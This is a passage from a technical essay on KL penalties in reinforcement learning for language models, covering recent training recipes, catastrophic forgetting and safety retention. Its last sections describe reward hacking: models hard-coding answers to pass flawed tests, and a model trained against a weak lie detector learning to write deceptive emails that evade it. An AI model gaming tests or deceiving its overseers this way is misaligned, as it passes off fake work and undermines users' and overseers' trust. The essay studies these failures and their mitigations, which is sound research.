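*APO* (2025), which studies models that reason about images, comes closest to supporting the argument that the penalty preserves skills. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on a visual mathematics benchmark for most of training, but its score eventually began to fall. With the penalty, the score rose steadily, and the model did consistently better on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the later decline to forgetting. Forgetting is consistent with the general benchmark results, but the model was practicing the kind of task on which its score fell, so overfitting or instability could also explain the decline.

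### What recent open recipes do

By 2026, several prominent open training recipes omitted the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on language-model training, Lambert reports that GLM-5 was trained without it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's group compared training with and without the penalty for TMax, a command-line agent. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out.

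Developers still restrain their policies, but now relative to the policy that generated the training data instead of the original model. Large training systems generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. An agent's task may also take dozens of turns, during which the policy can change. In TMax, training was stable below five turns and became less stable beyond ten. According to Lambert, the main danger in such systems is a gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi therefore ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two. This limits harmful updates without holding the model near its original behavior.

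In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the penalty for only part of a trillion-parameter model's training. The first stage strongly amplified rare reasoning steps, which also increased the mismatch between the two programs, so they added a reverse KL penalty for stability. They then trimmed the resulting model's shortest correct solutions and trained the original base model on them. They resumed reinforcement learning from this new model without the penalty because they thought it would restrict exploration.

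### An imperfect natural experiment

This history resembles a natural experiment on the two reasons for the penalty, because the training method stayed much the same while the reward changed from one that was easy to exploit to one that developers considered hard to exploit. If the penalty mainly prevented exploits, developers should have been able to drop it after the change. They should have needed it as much as before if it mainly preserved skills, because an accurate reward for mathematics does not protect a model's knowledge of chemistry.

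Many developers dropped the penalty, and some explicitly gave the first reason. Lambert also attributes the penalty's smaller role to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimization. This is good evidence of what those developers wanted from the penalty, but weaker evidence of what it did. Most of them judged their models on the kind of task they had trained, so a model could lose other skills without affecting its scores.

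The groups also changed several things at once, and "the penalty" wasn't the same in every run. GRPO and the Skywork comparison estimate the divergence at each sampled token as

k₃ = r − 1 − log r, where r = π₀/π

and add it directly to the training loss. On average, k₃ equals the reverse KL. But as *A Comedy of Estimators* shows, differentiating it in this way produces the gradient of a forward KL at each token, measured on text that the current policy writes. This is the same direction as the kickstarting penalty in NetHack, and it suits skill retention better than exploit suppression.

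A simpler estimate, −log r, has another problem when developers add it to the loss: its gradient averages to zero, so it only adds noise. Subtracting the same quantity from the reward gives the correct reverse-KL gradient. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this version outscored the GRPO version by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Some disappointing results with a penalty may therefore reflect how developers implemented it.

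### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning drifts less than supervised fine-tuning because it trains on the model's own samples. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it also forgets less for the same reason. Many policies can solve a new task, and training on the model's own samples tends to find one close to the original. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward answers it would rarely have given.

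Lambert describes an experiment that tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own samples or because it makes wrong answers less likely, which fine-tuning on good examples doesn't do. Using the model's own samples accounted for the whole difference, and making wrong answers less likely had no discernible effect. Chen and colleagues also emphasize the model's own samples in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), and they found that the KL penalty played only a limited part.

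Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use Chen and colleagues' simplified model to show how fine-tuning erases an old behavior. A policy divides its probability between an old behavior, with share w, and a new one. If the two behaviors don't overlap and every training example shows the new one, the loss includes the term

log[1/(1 − w)]

This is 0.69 when the old behavior has half the probability, 0.11 when it has a tenth, and zero only when it has none. Fine-tuning therefore keeps reducing the old behavior's share even if the model has already learned both behaviors perfectly.

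They contrast this with reverse-KL training toward a target in which the old behavior keeps a fixed share, so the best policy retains it. But a reward for the new task alone doesn't guarantee that the target includes the old behavior. For one related method, they show that the policy can abandon the lower-reward behavior if the KL anchor is too weak. The theory therefore explains why fine-tuning causes forgetting, but gives less assurance that reinforcement learning without a penalty prevents it.

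### Reinforcement learning still forgets

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* tested this on harder material. The researchers trained vision-language models on five tasks in a row: questions about medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets released in 2025 on which the models did poorly at first, to make it less likely that pretraining had already covered them. The penalty applied only to the task being trained. The next table compares average accuracy measured just after the model learned each task with average accuracy at the end of the sequence.

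| Model size and training | Just after learning | At the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, supervised fine-tuning | 57.5% | 35.3% | 22.2 |
| 2 billion, GRPO without a penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| 2 billion, GRPO with a penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |
| 4 billion, supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| 4 billion, GRPO without a penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4 billion, GRPO with a penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |

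Reinforcement learning lowered accuracy about half as much as fine-tuning did, as the 2025 papers suggest it would, but the drop was still large. The larger model's accuracy on navigation fell from 46% to 15% without the penalty and from 54% to 33% with it.

The paper concludes that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. The penalty clearly made learning harder for the smaller model, which learned so much less with it that its final average was lower. But the claim about forgetting seems too strong, because in both models the drop after learning was 4 to 5 points smaller with the penalty. Some of that difference may arise because a model that learns less has less to lose, but this can't explain much of it for the larger model, which learned nearly as much with the penalty as without it.

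The paper's theoretical argument is more persuasive. It proves that

loss on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D/2)

where B is the range of the old task's reward and H the maximum number of tokens in an answer. D is the average forward KL per token between the old policy and the new one, measured on the old task's questions and the old policy's answers. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 500 tokens. If D is 0.0001, the old task can lose at most 16 percentage points. If D is 0.001, it can lose up to 50.

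A penalty on the current task controls this divergence only if the old and new data are similar enough, as discussed in the Minecraft section. Training on financial charts may involve nothing like navigation, so a model can stay close to its old behavior on charts while its navigation changes.

This explains most of the apparent conflict with the 2025 papers. They compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning does forget less. *RL Forgets!* tests whether the remaining forgetting is small enough to ignore, and on these tasks it isn't. The choice of tasks matters too. The paper argues that some earlier tests either used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which it may have seen in pretraining, or trained it on a single narrow task. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting very well in their experiments, but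 that prediction can fail when the tasks have less in common.

The paper's own remedy records which weights changed most during each task and penalizes later changes to those weights, much like the weight penalty in the NetHack study. It doesn't use the current-task penalty. With this remedy, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% at the end and lost only 2.4 points. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the benefit came from choosing the right ones.

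The skill at risk can also be a safety behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with many settings. The further a model moved from its safety-trained version, the more its safety and helpfulness scores fell, though larger models lost less. In this case, preserving skills is a safety measure, even though the mathematics training contains no reward exploit.

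Their solution prepares the model before anyone fine-tunes it. Training maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within a set KL distance could have. For small distances ρ, this is roughly

average reward − √(2ρ · variance of the reward)

With ρ at 0.02, a policy that always earns a reward of 0.8 scores 0.80, while one that earns a reward of 1 in 85% of cases and 0 otherwise scores 0.78, even though its average reward is higher. Later training has fewer bad answers to amplify when it starts from the first policy. A mathematics model trained with this method and then on programming kept 22% higher mathematical accuracy than a model trained with GRPO.

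### When the checker can be fooled

Checkers have flaws as well. In the visual-spatial experiments, the reward required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. Some outputs satisfied this format with no reasoning at all. The researchers added a reward for length, and some outputs then collected it by repeating the markers with nothing useful between them. Mathematics answers leave less room for this, especially in *DAPO*, which converted every answer to an integer so that it was easy to compare. *DAPO* still had to fix its default reward rule, which punished sound reasoning that ran past the length limit.

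Programming offers more opportunities to exploit the reward. A model that can see the tests may write code that checks for their inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. If the tests are correct but incomplete, this special-casing earns the same reward as a real solution. A reverse KL penalty with any positive coefficient then preserves the reference policy's ratio between the two. If the reference writes five correct programs for every special-cased one, so does the best policy under the penalty. Without a penalty, any ratio scores equally well.

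It takes a much stronger penalty to help when a test is wrong, because special-casing then earns more. Suppose the reward is the number of tests passed out of three, and one test expects the wrong output. A correct program earns 2 points, a special-cased one 3 and a broken one 0. With invented probabilities for the reference, the formula from the first section gives these results:

| Coefficient | Correct | Special-cased | Broken |
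|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 4.5 | 56.7% | 14.2% | 29.1% |
| 1.44 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.62 | 49.1% | 49.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% | Almost 0% |

No coefficient produces more than 62.5% correct programs, and even the best one more than doubles the rate of special-casing. A penalty strong enough to hold special-casing near its original rate also prevents most of the legitimate improvement.

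A 2025 experiment used this kind of flawed test to study an alternative called recontextualization. The method generates answers to a prompt that discourages a specific misbehavior, then trains the model as if it had given those answers to a prompt that permits or even requests the misbehavior. The model therefore practices behaving well even when the prompt invites it not to.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. They sampled several programs for each problem and fine-tuned the model on those that passed the most tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all three tests after the wrong one was fixed. Standard training raised the rate of special-casing to as much as a third. With recontextualization, the rate was about 11%, and more than 53% of programs were correct. In the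 most successful version, the first prompt told the model never to hard-code test cases, and the second told it to do anything to pass the tests.

That experiment used supervised fine-tuning on selected programs and didn't test a KL penalty. A second experiment did, but its reward came from a learned model instead of a checker. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write emails. A lie detector that caught 70% of lies supplied labels for the reward model, with 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. A lie would therefore score −0.1 on average, but one that evaded the detector would score higher than a truthful answer. The true reward was zero for any deceptive answer.

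Standard training raised the share of deceptive answers from 11% to as much as 60%. A strong enough KL penalty prevented this, but the model gained less reward than with recontextualization. This is direct evidence that a penalty can suppress an exploit, and also that it can reduce the improvement the designers wanted. Recontextualized models had low rates of deception and the highest true reward, and one version reduced deception to 1.7 percentage points below its starting rate. However, recontextualization made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

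The researchers also repeated the training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, which is close to a control trained on the true reward. Standard training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4% and raised the true reward from 0.92 to 1.9. Recontextualization did slightly worse, with 6.0% deception and a true reward of 1.71. The contrast with the weaker detector suggests that the flawed reward caused the earlier deception, since the model, task and training method were the same.
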